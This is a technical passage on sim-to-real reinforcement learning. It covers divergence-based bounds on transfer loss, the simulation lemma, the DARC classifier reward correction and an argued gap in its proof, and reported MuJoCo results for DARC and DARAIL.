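In the building example, the halved bound holds with equality. The robot makes only one decision, so the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ becomes 1, and the total variation equals $p$, the probability of taking the shortcut. Rewards run from 0 to 10, so the bound is $J_{\text{real}} \ge 7 + 3p - 10p = 7 - 7p$. The right-hand side equals the robot's return in the real building, so no general bound of this form could have a smaller constant.

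Daoudi and colleagues also give a version with two terms, which separates where the policy goes from what happens there:

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \ge J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathrm{TV}(d^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}, d^{\pi}_{\text{real}}) + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}}\left[\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a), P_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a))\right]\right).$$

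The proof of the two-term version uses an intermediate case, in which the policy meets states as often as it does in the simulator but each next state comes from the real dynamics. Moving from the real system to this case changes only how often the policy meets each state, which gives the first term. Moving from this case to the simulator changes only the dynamics, which gives the second. In the building, the first term is zero because the robot makes its decision in the same place in both systems, and the second is $p$. By the triangle inequality, the one-term version is never weaker. Daoudi and colleagues prefer it because the two-term version contains the transition probabilities of both systems, which are unknown.

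The bound carries over to KL through Pinsker's inequality, the rule that KL is at least twice the square of total variation. Substituting it gives

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \ge J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\nu^{\pi}_{\text{sim}} \,\|\, \nu^{\pi}_{\text{real}})}.$$

Because the bound on the loss grows with the square root of the KL divergence, halving it requires dividing the divergence by four. With the numbers above, limiting the loss to 2 requires a KL of at most 0.0002, and at a KL of 0.5 the bound is already uninformative. Daoudi and colleagues also require that the simulated visitation distribution give no probability to transitions outside the support of the real one, because otherwise the KL is infinite and the bound is useless.

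Their Jensen-Shannon version has a constant of 4 in place of $\sqrt{2}$ and assumes that the state and action spaces are finite and that both distributions give every transition some probability. Neither condition is necessary. The total variation distance from each distribution to their even mixture is half the distance between the two distributions, so applying Pinsker's inequality to both KL terms shows that the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at least $\tfrac12 \mathrm{TV}^2$. This gives a constant of $2\sqrt{2}$ and holds even when the real system never produces some simulated transitions.

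### From faithful transfer to a good policy

So far the bound compares one policy with itself in two systems. A robot that never moves may transfer perfectly and still be useless. To show that training with the penalty finds a policy that is good in reality, write $C$ for $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, use total variation as $D$, and set the penalty weight to $C$. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the best penalised score, then for any other policy $\pi$

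$$J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\text{sim}}(\hat\pi) - C\,D(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - C\,D(\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - 2C\,D(\pi).$$

The outer steps apply the bound, once in each direction, and the middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ has the best score. The trained policy's real return is therefore at least that of any alternative minus twice the alternative's penalty. In the building example, the detour has no penalty, so the trained policy earns at least 7.

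Before this reasoning was used with fixed simulators, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018) applied it to simulators learned from data in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*. They subtract a discrepancy bound from the predicted return, choose the policy and learned simulator that maximise the result, collect new real data and repeat. They prove that real return never falls from one round to the next if the family of simulators contains the true dynamics and each round finds the exact maximum, which training a neural network does not ensure. Under these assumptions, the previous policy paired with the true dynamics is always a candidate and has a discrepancy of zero, so the chosen pair's guaranteed return is at least the previous policy's real return.

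*MOPO* (2020) proves a similar result for policies learned from a fixed dataset, using a penalty on the estimated uncertainty of a learned model. The resulting policy does as well as any policy that stays where the uncertainty is small, up to a term that grows with that uncertainty. When the model is perfect and the estimated uncertainty is zero, it does as well as the best policy overall.

The weight in this proof is often impractically large. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ is 200. In the building example, $C$ is 20, although any weight above 3 on total variation is enough to make the detour score higher. The proof needs a larger weight because it must hold for every reward function of the given size, including one that puts the largest losses on the transitions the simulator gets wrong.

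### The shortcut with a penalty

Suppose the real barrier is faulty and lets the robot through 1% of the time. In the simulator the shortcut always reaches the goal. The KL divergence for a robot that always takes it is $\log(1/0.01)$, about 4.6, and for a robot that takes it with probability $p$ it is $4.6p$. The penalised return is

$$7 + 3p - 4.6\,\alpha\,p.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the shortcut scores $10 - 4.6 = 5.4$ and the detour scores 7, so training picks the detour. This is the right choice because the shortcut would earn 0.1 on the real system.

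If every reward is multiplied by ten, as when an engineer converts centimetres to millimetres, the task is unchanged and the same policies remain best in each system. But the shortcut now scores $100 - 4.6 = 95.4$ against the detour's 70, so the penalty no longer prevents the exploit. The detour scores higher only if the weight exceeds $30/4.6$, about 6.5, compared with 0.65 in the original units. Divergence isn't measured in units of reward, so the weight has to convert it, and a value that worked on one task may not suit another.

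The threshold also depends on how wrong the simulator is. The table keeps the original rewards and varies the chance that the real barrier opens.

| Chance that the barrier opens | Real return of the shortcut | KL penalty at weight 1 | Penalised score at weight 1 | Weight above which the detour wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | infinite | minus infinity | any positive weight |
| 1% | 0.1 | 4.61 | 5.39 | 0.65 |
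| 50% | 5 | 0.69 | 9.31 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 8 | 0.22 | 9.78 | 13.4 |

At weight 1, the penalty prevents the shortcut when the barrier almost never opens. It fails to do so when the barrier opens half the time, even though the detour is still better by 2. When the barrier opens 80% of the time, the shortcut is the better route, and a weight above 13.4 would wrongly rule it out. A weight of about 8.4 happens to give the right answer however often the barrier opens, but finding that number requires knowing the rewards of both routes.

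Too large a penalty weight $\alpha$ causes a different failure. If the simulated floor along the detour has slightly too much grip, adding 0.1 to the KL divergence, the detour scores $7 - 0.1\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is above 70, the robot does better by standing still, which scores zero.

One way to remove the dependence on reward scale is to limit divergence and maximise simulated return within that limit. Eysenbach and colleagues show that their penalty is equivalent to such a constraint for some value of the limit. With the 1% barrier, a limit of 0.46 keeps the probability of the shortcut at or below 0.1, whatever the units of reward. The engineer still has to choose the limit, but it measures only mismatch. Another way is to rescale the rewards during training. Daoudi and colleagues found that their method worked best when the penalty and the reward term were on a similar scale. They recommend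 a weight near 1 with PPO, a common training algorithm, because the version they used normalises its estimates of how much better each action is than the average.

A barrier that never opens makes the KL infinite, which makes training hard. Many policies give every action some small probability during learning, so they would all score minus infinity, whether they took the shortcut once in a million runs or every time. The scores would then give the learner no direction for improvement.

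Jensen-Shannon stays finite and equals $p \log 2$ here, about 0.69 for a robot that always takes the shortcut. At weight 1, however, the shortcut scores 9.31, which is still the highest score. Any divergence with a maximum limits the penalty for a given weight, so the reward from a large enough exploit will always exceed it.

The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence also matters. The order used above penalises simulated transitions that are rare in reality, and the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\nu_{\text{real}} \,\|\, \nu_{\text{sim}})$, penalises real transitions that are rare in simulation. With the 1% barrier, the reverse is infinite because the real robot usually hits the barrier and the simulated one never does.

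### Small errors over a long horizon

Many simulators have small errors at every step, and these can make the visitation distributions differ as much as one large error, such as a barrier, does. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 per step. It never falls in the simulator, but in reality it falls with probability 0.01 at each step, cannot get up, and earns nothing afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total variation between the two transition visitations is about 0.5, the value at which the bound of Daoudi and colleagues becomes vacuous. The simulated return is 100 and the real one is about 50.

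*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses a two-state system of this kind to prove that no better general limit exists. The simulation lemma is the standard result for bounding the error in predicted return that an error in the dynamics can cause. In its classical form, for rewards between 0 and 1 and a total variation of at most $\delta$ at each step, the error in return is at most $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. The usual proof adds $\delta$ to the misplaced probability at every step, so after enough steps the total exceeds 1.

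Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the two state distributions instead. At least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the overlap survives each step, so at least $(1-\delta)^t$ remains after $t$ steps. Summing over time gives

$$|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

This equals the earlier limit on the size of a reversal, written in terms of $\gamma$. The error acts like extra discounting, as if each run had an additional chance $\delta$ of ending at every step. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and a maximum return of 100, the two bounds compare as follows.

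| Total variation per step | Classical bound on the gap | Bound of Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83 |

When errors are small, the tighter analysis makes little difference and the growth is real. An error of one part in a thousand per step can reduce the return by 9%. The possible loss doubles when comparing the best simulated policy with the best real one, because the simulator may overestimate the first policy's return and underestimate the second's. For tasks with a fixed number of steps $H$, Wagenmaker and colleagues give the corresponding limit as $2H^2$ times the error per step. At 100 steps and an error of 0.001, the limit is 20 out of 100.

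These bounds use the largest error anywhere in the simulator, so they are a poor guide to individual policies. *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (2025) still relies on a bound of this form. In the building, that bound would guarantee nothing about the detour, because the error at the shortcut is as large as it can be. The version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) replaces the largest error with the average error over the policy's own simulated visits, which is zero for the detour.

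### What the argument takes for granted

The proof uses the same reward function for the simulator and the real system. If real rewards differ from simulated ones by up to 0.01 per step, Lobel and Parr's bound allows a further loss of 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$, even with perfect dynamics. No penalty on transitions can detect this reward error. For example, a detour that earned 5 in the real building and 7 in the simulator would have a divergence of zero.

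The one-term proof does not require the state to be fully observed. It only averages rewards over transitions and never uses the assumption that the current state determines what can happen next. It therefore still holds if $s$ is a camera image, as long as the reward depends only on what the camera records. Otherwise, the recorded transitions could match while the real task fails, for example because a loose part may look identical to a properly seated one.

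Observing more than the task requires creates the opposite problem. Dann and colleagues describe an environment in which a television shows static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts every policy's return correctly, yet the missing noise makes the KL divergence between trajectories large. If that television were in the detour corridor and added 2 to the KL, the detour would score 5 at weight 1, while the shortcut with the 1% barrier would score 5.4. This harmless mismatch would push the robot back to the exploit. The bound would still be true, but too loose for the detour to help choose between the routes. An engineer can reduce this risk by comparing only the variables that affect reward or later motion, if she knows which they are.

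In continuous spaces, total variation and KL can make the guarantee vacuous, because they reach their maximum as soon as the simulated and real outcomes stop overlapping, even if the outcomes are close together. Luo and colleagues give a bound for deterministic systems that uses the distance between outcomes instead. The gap between simulated and real return is at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average prediction error times $L$, the most that future return can change per unit of distance. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 2 centimetres at each step and $L = 5$ per metre, the bound is 0.9, out of a largest return of 10 for rewards up to 1. Dann and colleagues prove a similar result for random dynamics with the Wasserstein distance. Luo and colleagues call the assumption of a finite $L$ strong. Near the edge of a barrier, a centimetre may separate a clear path from a collision, and $L$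 is then very large.

Measuring the divergence also requires data from the real system, and that data depends on the policy being trained. Luo and colleagues point out that a bound containing this term would need fresh real trajectories for every policy the optimiser evaluates. They consider it "rather difficult, if not impossible" to build a bound that holds for all policies and all simulators, so they use one that holds near a reference policy whose real trajectories they have recorded. Daoudi and colleagues likewise use data from an earlier policy in place of data from the current one.

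Using old data adds a condition that Dann and colleagues call coverage. If the new policy visits some state-action pair up to $\kappa$ times as often as the data does, its average error can be up to $\kappa$ times the average error measured on the data. In the earlier recording, where one transition in a thousand involved the barrier, $\kappa$ is 1,000 for a policy that heads for the barrier every time, so a measured error of 0.001 could still mean an error on every run. If the data contains no such transitions, $\kappa$ is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies.

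### When the simulator cannot show the best behaviour

The guarantee for the trained policy subtracts twice the penalty of whichever policy it is compared with. If the policy that performs best on the real system behaves very differently in the simulator, the guarantee relative to that policy is weak.

Suppose the real building has a door that opens when pushed, and the route through it earns 9. The simulator models the door as a solid wall, so a simulated robot that pushes it stays put and earns nothing. The policy that uses the door then has a simulated return of 0 and an infinite KL penalty, so training rejects it whatever the penalty's weight. Training instead chooses a detour that transfers perfectly but earns 7, and the robot never learns that the door opens.

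Eysenbach and colleagues rule out such cases with two assumptions. Every transition that is possible in reality must also be possible in the simulator, and the best real policy must earn a similar return in both. They regard the second assumption as lightweight, and it often is when the simulator permits too much. If the simulator omits a barrier, for example, the best real policy avoids the barrier anyway. But the assumption can fail completely when the simulator permits too little. The first assumption is stronger than the building example requires. Hitting the barrier is possible only in reality, which violates the assumption, yet the detour is available in both systems.

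In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a training simulator that allowed fewer actions than the real system. They froze one component of the robot's action at zero in that simulator and left it working in a second simulator that stood in for the real system. They trained policies with Eysenbach and colleagues' reward correction, which uses classifiers to estimate a penalty of this kind. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the return fell when they moved the policy to the second simulator. More training and more data from the second simulator did not remove the shortfall.

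Even an exact penalty could not have taught the robot to use the frozen joint. The two systems agree only when the policy commands that joint to do nothing, so a large weight on the penalty would favour a gait that does not use it. The drop in return on Ant shows that the trained policy did not transfer faithfully either. Guo and colleagues respond by adding a stage of imitation learning, and they replace the assumption about the best policy's return with one about how much the dynamics differ.

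*Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its learned policy directly with the best policy for the real system, which is the comparison an engineer cares about. For this comparison, it still assumes a limit on how much performance the best real policy loses under the simulator's dynamics.

Some real data may not be enough to close the gap. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct two possible real systems that are equally close to the same simulator. A learner that runs the simulator's best policy in reality, with occasional random actions, needs on the order of $2^H$ episodes to tell which system it is in, where $H$ is the number of steps in the task. For 50 steps, that is about a million billion episodes. With fewer episodes, its return on at least one of the systems is below the best possible by at least 1/32 of the simulator's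 per-step error. This result applies to this way of exploring, and the same researchers avoid needing exponentially many episodes by training policies in the simulator specifically to explore.

### Faithful transfer and the right reward

Dann and colleagues note that the closeness of two trajectory distributions does not depend on the reward function. If the total variation between a policy's transition visitations in simulation and in reality is 0.01 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the simulated and real returns differ by at most 2 under every reward function with values between $-1$ and 1. A designer who inspects the simulated runs and finds a mistake in the reward can therefore write a new one, score the old runs with it, and get a reliable estimate of how the same policy would score in reality.

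The penalty doesn't reveal the mistake, though. The robot that earned its reward by parking on the wrong side of a thin wall would do the same in the simulator and the real system, so its divergence is zero and increasing the penalty weight doesn't change its score.

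## Penalising transitions that the real system would not produce

Penalising a simulated transition for being unrealistic requires knowing how much less likely it is in the real system than in the simulator. Engineers usually know neither probability, but they can estimate the ratio with a domain classifier, a model that learns to tell simulated transitions from real ones. In 2020 Eysenbach and colleagues used this idea in Domain Adaptation with Rewards from Classifiers (DARC), a method that corrects the reward at every simulated step using two classifiers.

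### A forerunner that ignored actions

Wulfmeier, Posner and Abbeel (2017), in *Mutual Alignment Transfer Learning*, had already used a domain classifier in the reward. They train one policy in the simulator and another on the robot at the same time. The classifier receives a state, or a short sequence of states, and estimates which system it came from. Each policy receives its task reward plus a weighted bonus for visiting states that the classifier attributes to the other system, which pushes both policies towards visiting the same states.

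The aim was to speed up learning on the robot, but every experiment used a second simulator in place of a real robot. In the hardest test, the two simulators ran on different physics engines. A policy trained first in the original simulator then learned more slowly on the simulated robot than one that started from scratch, but the alignment bonus still helped. A bonus weight of 0.1 suited most tasks, but it was too small when the robot's only other reward was for not falling, because standing still was then the safest choice. The method also runs half-trained policies on the robot, and Wulfmeier (2019) acknowledges in *Efficient Supervision for Robot Learning* that this requires safeguards such as torque limits and a virtual boundary around the workspace.

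Because the classifier never receives the action, it can miss a difference in dynamics. Eysenbach and colleagues showed this in a gridworld, a simple environment where an agent moves between squares. In one square, "up" and "down" had opposite effects in the two systems. A random policy moves up from that square as often as down in both systems, so pairs of successive states have the same distribution and the classifier can't tell the systems apart. A classifier that also receives the action can, because "up" moves the agent down in only one of them. DARC, whose classifiers do receive the action, succeeded in 80% of trials, while the 2017 method succeeded in none.

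### Deriving the reward correction

DARC starts from an ideal distribution over trajectories in the real system, in which the real dynamics determine what can happen and trajectories with more reward are more probable:

$$p^*(\tau) \propto \rho_0(s_0) \prod_t P_{\text{real}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\; \exp\Big(\sum_t r_t\Big)$$

Each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory $e$ times as probable, about 2.7 times. The policy should produce simulated trajectories that look like draws from this distribution, so DARC minimises the KL divergence from the policy's simulated trajectory distribution to the ideal one. The starting terms cancel, which leaves

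$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{sim}} \,\|\, p^*) = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{sim}}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \log P_{\text{sim}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log P_{\text{real}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - r_t\Big] + c,$$

where the constant $c$ does not depend on the policy. Minimising this is the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{sim}}}\Big[\sum_t r_t + \Delta r_t - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big], \qquad \Delta r_t = \log P_{\text{real}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log P_{\text{sim}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

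The last term in the objective averages to the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. Several standard algorithms already include this bonus because it keeps a policy from settling too early on one way of acting. The new part is the reward correction, $\Delta r$, which is zero when a transition is equally likely in the simulator and the real system, and a large penalty when the simulator makes it much too likely.

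The correction can also be positive. The robot that pushes a box to a mark succeeds 90% of the time in the simulator and 50% in reality, so a simulated success gets a correction of $\log(0.5/0.9) = -0.59$ and a simulated failure gets $\log(0.5/0.1) = +1.61$. The average over simulated pushes is $-0.37$, the negative of the KL divergence for the same push in the earlier table. Over a whole run, the expected total correction is minus the KL divergence between the policy's simulated and real trajectory distributions.

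The derivation sets the penalty weight to 1, so the strength of the correction depends on the units of reward, as with any fixed weight. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest, as future work, adjusting the weight during training according to how much the policy is exploiting the simulator.

### Two classifiers and Bayes' rule

Suppose an engineer has mixed simulated and real transitions in one dataset. Given only a state and action, there are certain odds that the record is real. Bayes' rule gives the new odds once she also looks at the next state:

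$$\frac{p(\text{real} \mid s,a,s')}{p(\text{sim} \mid s,a,s')} = \frac{p(\text{real} \mid s,a)}{p(\text{sim} \mid s,a)} \times \frac{P_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s,a)}{P_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s,a)}$$

The last factor is the ratio that DARC needs. One classifier estimates the odds on the left from the whole transition, and another estimates the odds from the state and action alone. $\Delta r$ is the logarithm of the first odds minus the logarithm of the second, so DARC does not require a model of either system's dynamics.

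The table works this out for 1,000 simulated pushes of the box and 100 real ones.

| Outcome | Simulated pushes | Real pushes | Odds of "real" from the whole transition | Odds of "real" from state and action | Ratio | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the mark | 900 | 50 | 1 to 18 | 1 to 10 | 0.56 | −0.59 |
| Stays put | 100 | 50 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 10 | 5 | +1.61 |

The corrections match the ones calculated from the true probabilities.

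With the whole-transition classifier alone, the correction would also depend on how much data each system contributed for a given state and action. Suppose the dataset contains 1,000 simulated trips along the detour and 10 real ones, and the simulator models the detour perfectly. The odds that a trip is real are 1 to 100, so the detour would get a correction of $-4.6$, as large as the penalty on the shortcut when the barrier opens 1% of the time. The state-action classifier gives the same odds, and subtracting their logarithm makes the correction zero. When Eysenbach and colleagues removed the state-action classifier, performance on a robot arm fell considerably.

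In each training cycle, the current policy takes ten steps in the simulator for every one in the real system. The new data update both classifiers, and the policy then learns from simulated transitions with corrected rewards. The real transitions train only the classifiers, so the method doesn't require measuring reward in the real system. It still requires running a partly trained policy there, as the 2017 method does.

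### The guarantee and a gap in its proof

Since the penalty is equivalent to a limit on divergence, DARC in effect chooses from a restricted set of policies. Eysenbach and colleagues define the policies that do not exploit the dynamics as

$$\Pi_{\text{no exploit}} = \Big\{\pi : \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{sim}}}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t) \,\|\, P_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon \Big\}.$$

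The value of $\varepsilon$ is the total divergence of the policy with the best corrected return. The engineer doesn't choose it, and it can be large if the simulator is badly wrong.

Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the real system, and let $R_{\max}$ now stand for the largest return of a whole trajectory, with the entropy bonus included. The theorem is

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi_{\text{DARC}}) \ge J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*) - 4R_{\max}\sqrt{\varepsilon/2},$$

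where both returns include the entropy bonus. With $R_{\max} = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, DARC's policy would lose at most 4 compared with the best one.

The proof first shows that $\pi^*$ is in the set. DARC's policy has the highest simulated return in the set, so its simulated return is at least as high as that of $\pi^*$. By Pinsker's inequality, moving any policy in the set to the real system changes its return by at most $2R_{\max}\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. In the worst case, DARC's policy loses that much and $\pi^*$ gains that much, which gives the factor of 4.

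The opening step is invalid. The stated assumption is only that the simulated and real returns of $\pi^*$ differ by at most $2R_{\max}\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$, and the appendix asserts that this puts $\pi^*$ in the set. Every policy in the set has similar returns in the two systems, but a policy with similar returns need not be in the set, because its trajectories in the two systems can still be quite different.

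A change to the building example shows that the theorem can then fail. Suppose the shortcut is blocked in both systems, and the detour now passes through a revolving door. The door lets the robot out on the left in the simulator and on the right in reality, except for one time in a million in each. Both sides lead to the goal and earn 7. The only other route earns 1, and the simulator models it perfectly. The detour earns the same return in both systems, so the written assumption holds. But its KL divergence is 13.8, so its corrected score is $-6.8$ and DARC takes the other route. Without the entropy bonus, the chosen policy has no divergence, so $\varepsilon$ is zero and the theorem implies a real return of 7, but the robot earns only 1. With the bonus, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.006 and the theorem still implies a real return of more than 3.

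The fix is to assume that $\pi^*$ belongs to the set. Guo and colleagues state DARC's assumption in this form and call it stringent. Their own bound does not need this assumption, but it includes the divergence of the best real policy, which may be arbitrarily large.

A gridworld experiment in *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (2023) comes close to the revolving door case. Certain moves lead to different squares in the two systems, but the squares are about equally good. DARC still penalised those moves, and its agent stayed stuck in a room. The paper instead compares the long-term value of the next states, not their probabilities, and discards simulated transitions only where the values differ.

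### Crippled robots and a humanoid that stays upright

Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on three robots in MuJoCo: a seven-jointed arm, a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah and the four-legged Ant. The training simulator contained the intact robot. In a second simulator, which stood in for the real system, one joint received no torque, regardless of what the policy commanded. For each robot, they disabled the joint whose loss most harmed a policy trained only on the intact version. In a fourth task, they left the half-cheetah intact and rewarded it for running in either direction, but the second simulator had a wall three metres behind it.

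Policies trained without the correction did much worse in the "real" system than policies trained there directly. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat the final return of direct training while using 5 to 10 times fewer real transitions. The simpler method of training in the simulator and then continuing in the "real" system matched DARC on the arm and the disabled half-cheetah. Training directly in the "real" system with ten times as many updates per transition also worked quite well on the arm. Two methods that learn a model of the dynamics did well on the arm and half-cheetah but poorly on the Ant, whose state has 111 dimensions. Each result comes from three training runs.

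This penalty is well suited to a real system with a dead joint. Guo and colleagues observed that DARC's policy learns to send almost no command to the joint, so the intact and crippled robots behave alike. The best policy for the crippled robot also works unchanged in the simulator, so the assumption about $\pi^*$ holds.

Eysenbach and colleagues also tracked exploitation as it developed in the arm experiment. For the first 100,000 steps, they trained the policy on simulated reward alone and used the classifiers to calculate the correction without applying it. The correction fell steadily, which means that the policy was increasingly using transitions that the crippled arm could not produce. Once they added the correction to the reward, the correction began to rise, and it reached zero after about a million steps. The return in the "real" system did not start to improve until they applied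 the correction. Because the correction is calculated from the classifiers, zero means that the classifiers could no longer distinguish simulated transitions from real ones, though some difference may have remained.

Another experiment gave a simulated humanoid no task reward. Simulated episodes always lasted 300 steps, but in the "real" system a fall ended the episode. The correction therefore penalises the simulated robot for carrying on after a fall, which the real one never does. DARC's policy learned to stay standing for nearly the whole episode, while policies trained on the zero reward alone fell immediately. This is encouraging for simulators that model falls badly, like the ones in Singh's audit. However, this worked only because a fall ended the real episode. If both systems had let the robot lie on the floor for 300 steps, the correction would have been zero.

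### Where the classifiers go wrong

The classifiers have few real transitions to learn from, and a neural network can memorise them. It may then label every unfamiliar transition as simulated, even one that is equally likely in both systems. If it gives such a transition a 0.1% chance of being real when the correct figure is 50%, its log odds are wrong by 6.9, which is more than enough to outweigh the rewards in the building.

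Eysenbach and colleagues add random noise to the classifiers' inputs so that they can't rely on exact values. DARC did poorly on the arm with little or no noise, probably because the classifiers overfitted. It also did poorly with too much noise, because that hid the real differences. They used a standard deviation of 1 everywhere without tuning it.

Errors are also likely in states that the real data never reach. In those states, both classifiers should give a transition almost no chance of being real, so the correction is the difference between two extreme log odds. If one classifier gives a 0.1% chance of "real" and the other 0.01%, the correction has a magnitude of 2.3, although the two probabilities differ by less than 0.001. Ordinary training does little to make a network accurate at that scale.

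Deterministic systems cause a related difficulty. Eysenbach and colleagues say DARC's main limitation is that it needs the simulator's dynamics to be sufficiently random. If every simulated push moves the box exactly 2 metres and every real push moves it 1.98, the exact correction is minus infinity, even though the simulator is off by only 2 centimetres. They recommend adding noise to the simulator or combining several simulators, so that the simulated outcomes are more likely to include what really happens. The noise on the classifiers' inputs also helps, because it blurs the outcomes of both systems. If that noise has a standard deviation of 1, two fixed outcomes half a unit apart have a KL divergence of 0.125, and the divergence grows with the distance between them.

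Le Pham Van, Tran and Gupta (2024), in *Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support*, tested what happens when the simulator covers only part of the real dynamics. They added random disturbances to the next state on four MuJoCo robots, drawing them from ranges that differed between the two systems and overlapped a lot, moderately or only a little. DARC's real return dropped sharply as the overlap shrank.

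Le Pham Van and colleagues change the training data before correcting the reward. They sample realistic simulated transitions more often, then blend simulated and real transitions into artificial ones that lie between them. Removing either step lowered returns on the Walker, a two-legged robot. The full method beat continued training in the "real" system in nine of twelve cases, and the three exceptions were all on the half-cheetah. But a blend of two possible transitions may be impossible. If one robot passes a pillar on the left and another passes it on the right, their average goes through the pillar. The researchers acknowledge this risk and argue that discarding unrealistic simulated transitions before blending reduces it.

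### When the whole system is slightly off

The correction helps a policy choose behaviours that the simulator models well over those it models badly. If the simulator is equally wrong about every behaviour, the policy has no better option to choose. Eysenbach and colleagues note that DARC worked best on tasks with many solutions in simulation, only some of which were incompatible with the real dynamics.

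Their archery example shows how the method can fail here, although they present it as a success. An archer practises outdoors, where wind moves the arrow sideways by 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and competes indoors, where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.3. The best angle is $-0.8$ degrees outdoors and 0 indoors. Their plot of the corrected reward leads to an angle that works well indoors. To make the plot, they exponentiated the corrected reward of each outdoor shot, averaged the results and took the logarithm. Exponentiating turns the correction back into a probability ratio, which reweights the outdoor shots to represent indoor ones.

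DARC's objective, however, is the plain average of the corrected reward, and they report that plotting this gave nothing meaningful. This is because changing the angle moves the outdoor and indoor arrows by the same amount, so the KL divergence between their distributions is about 9.4 at every angle. Subtracting 9.4 from the average reward at every angle does not change their ranking, so the policy that maximises DARC's objective still aims $-0.8$ degrees into a wind that does not blow indoors.

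Guo and colleagues found large losses of this kind on simulated robots. In their frozen-joint tests, the training simulator froze the joint at every step for the half-cheetah and the arm (Reacher), and 80% of the time for the Ant and the Walker. In other tests, gravity in the "real" system was 1.5 times as strong. The table gives average returns, including those of DARAIL, the method they propose instead. Reacher's returns are negative because its reward subtracts the distance to a goal.

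| Robot and mismatch | DARC in the simulator | DARC in the "real" system | DARAIL in the "real" system | Best reference policy for the "real" system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, frozen joint | 6,995 | 4,133 | 7,067 | 8,543 |
| Ant, frozen joint | 5,197 | 4,280 | 5,357 | 6,183 |
| Walker, frozen joint | 3,896 | 2,669 | 4,366 | 3,899 |
| Reacher, frozen joint | −11.2 | −26.3 | −13.7 | −7.2 |
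| Half-cheetah, gravity | 4,897 | 653 | 4,093 | 6,894 |
| Ant, gravity | 2,170 | 1,587 | 3,472 | 5,320 |
| Walker, gravity | 4,130 | 257 | 4,409 | 4,254 |
| Reacher, gravity | −17.2 | −55.3 | −9.5 | −8.3 |

DARC's policy lost between 18% and 41% of its simulated return on the first three robots with a frozen joint. The Walker lost 94% of its simulated return under stronger gravity. Stronger gravity makes every step differ from the simulation, so the policy can't avoid the mismatch by choosing another gait.

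These losses do not contradict the theorem, whose guarantee is weak when $\varepsilon$ is large. But the frozen-joint result suggests that estimation error contributed too. Guo and colleagues explain that commands to the frozen joint have no effect in the simulator, so the policy learns arbitrary commands that do harm once the joint works. They treat this as an artefact of the set-up and attribute it to the violated assumption about $\pi^*$. Yet an accurate correction would have penalised those commands, because only a working joint responds to them. The policy kept issuing them, which suggests that the estimated penalty was too weak or wrong.

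### Imitating the simulated trajectories

Guo and colleagues reason that DARC's simulated trajectories may be good even when its policy is not. If the correction works, those trajectories resemble the best ones in the real system, and the remaining task is to find actions that produce them there. Suppose DARC's simulated robot drives straight down a corridor. If the real floor pulls the robot to the left, the same commands would take it into the wall, but a policy that steers slightly to the right could follow the simulated path.

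DARAIL, short for Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation Learning, therefore trains a second policy to imitate the first. It uses recordings of DARC's policy in the simulator as demonstrations. A discriminator, another classifier, learns to distinguish pairs of successive states in the demonstrations from pairs that the new policy produces, and the new policy earns reward for making them hard to tell apart. The discriminator ignores actions because if the new policy copied the actions as well, it would be the same as DARC's policy.

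In principle the new policy should practise in the real system. To save real data, DARAIL lets it practise in the simulator and weights each transition by the estimated ratio $\rho = P_{\text{real}}/P_{\text{sim}}$, which comes from the same two classifiers. Its reward is

$$R = -\log D(s,s') + \rho\,\big[r + \log D(s,s')\big],$$

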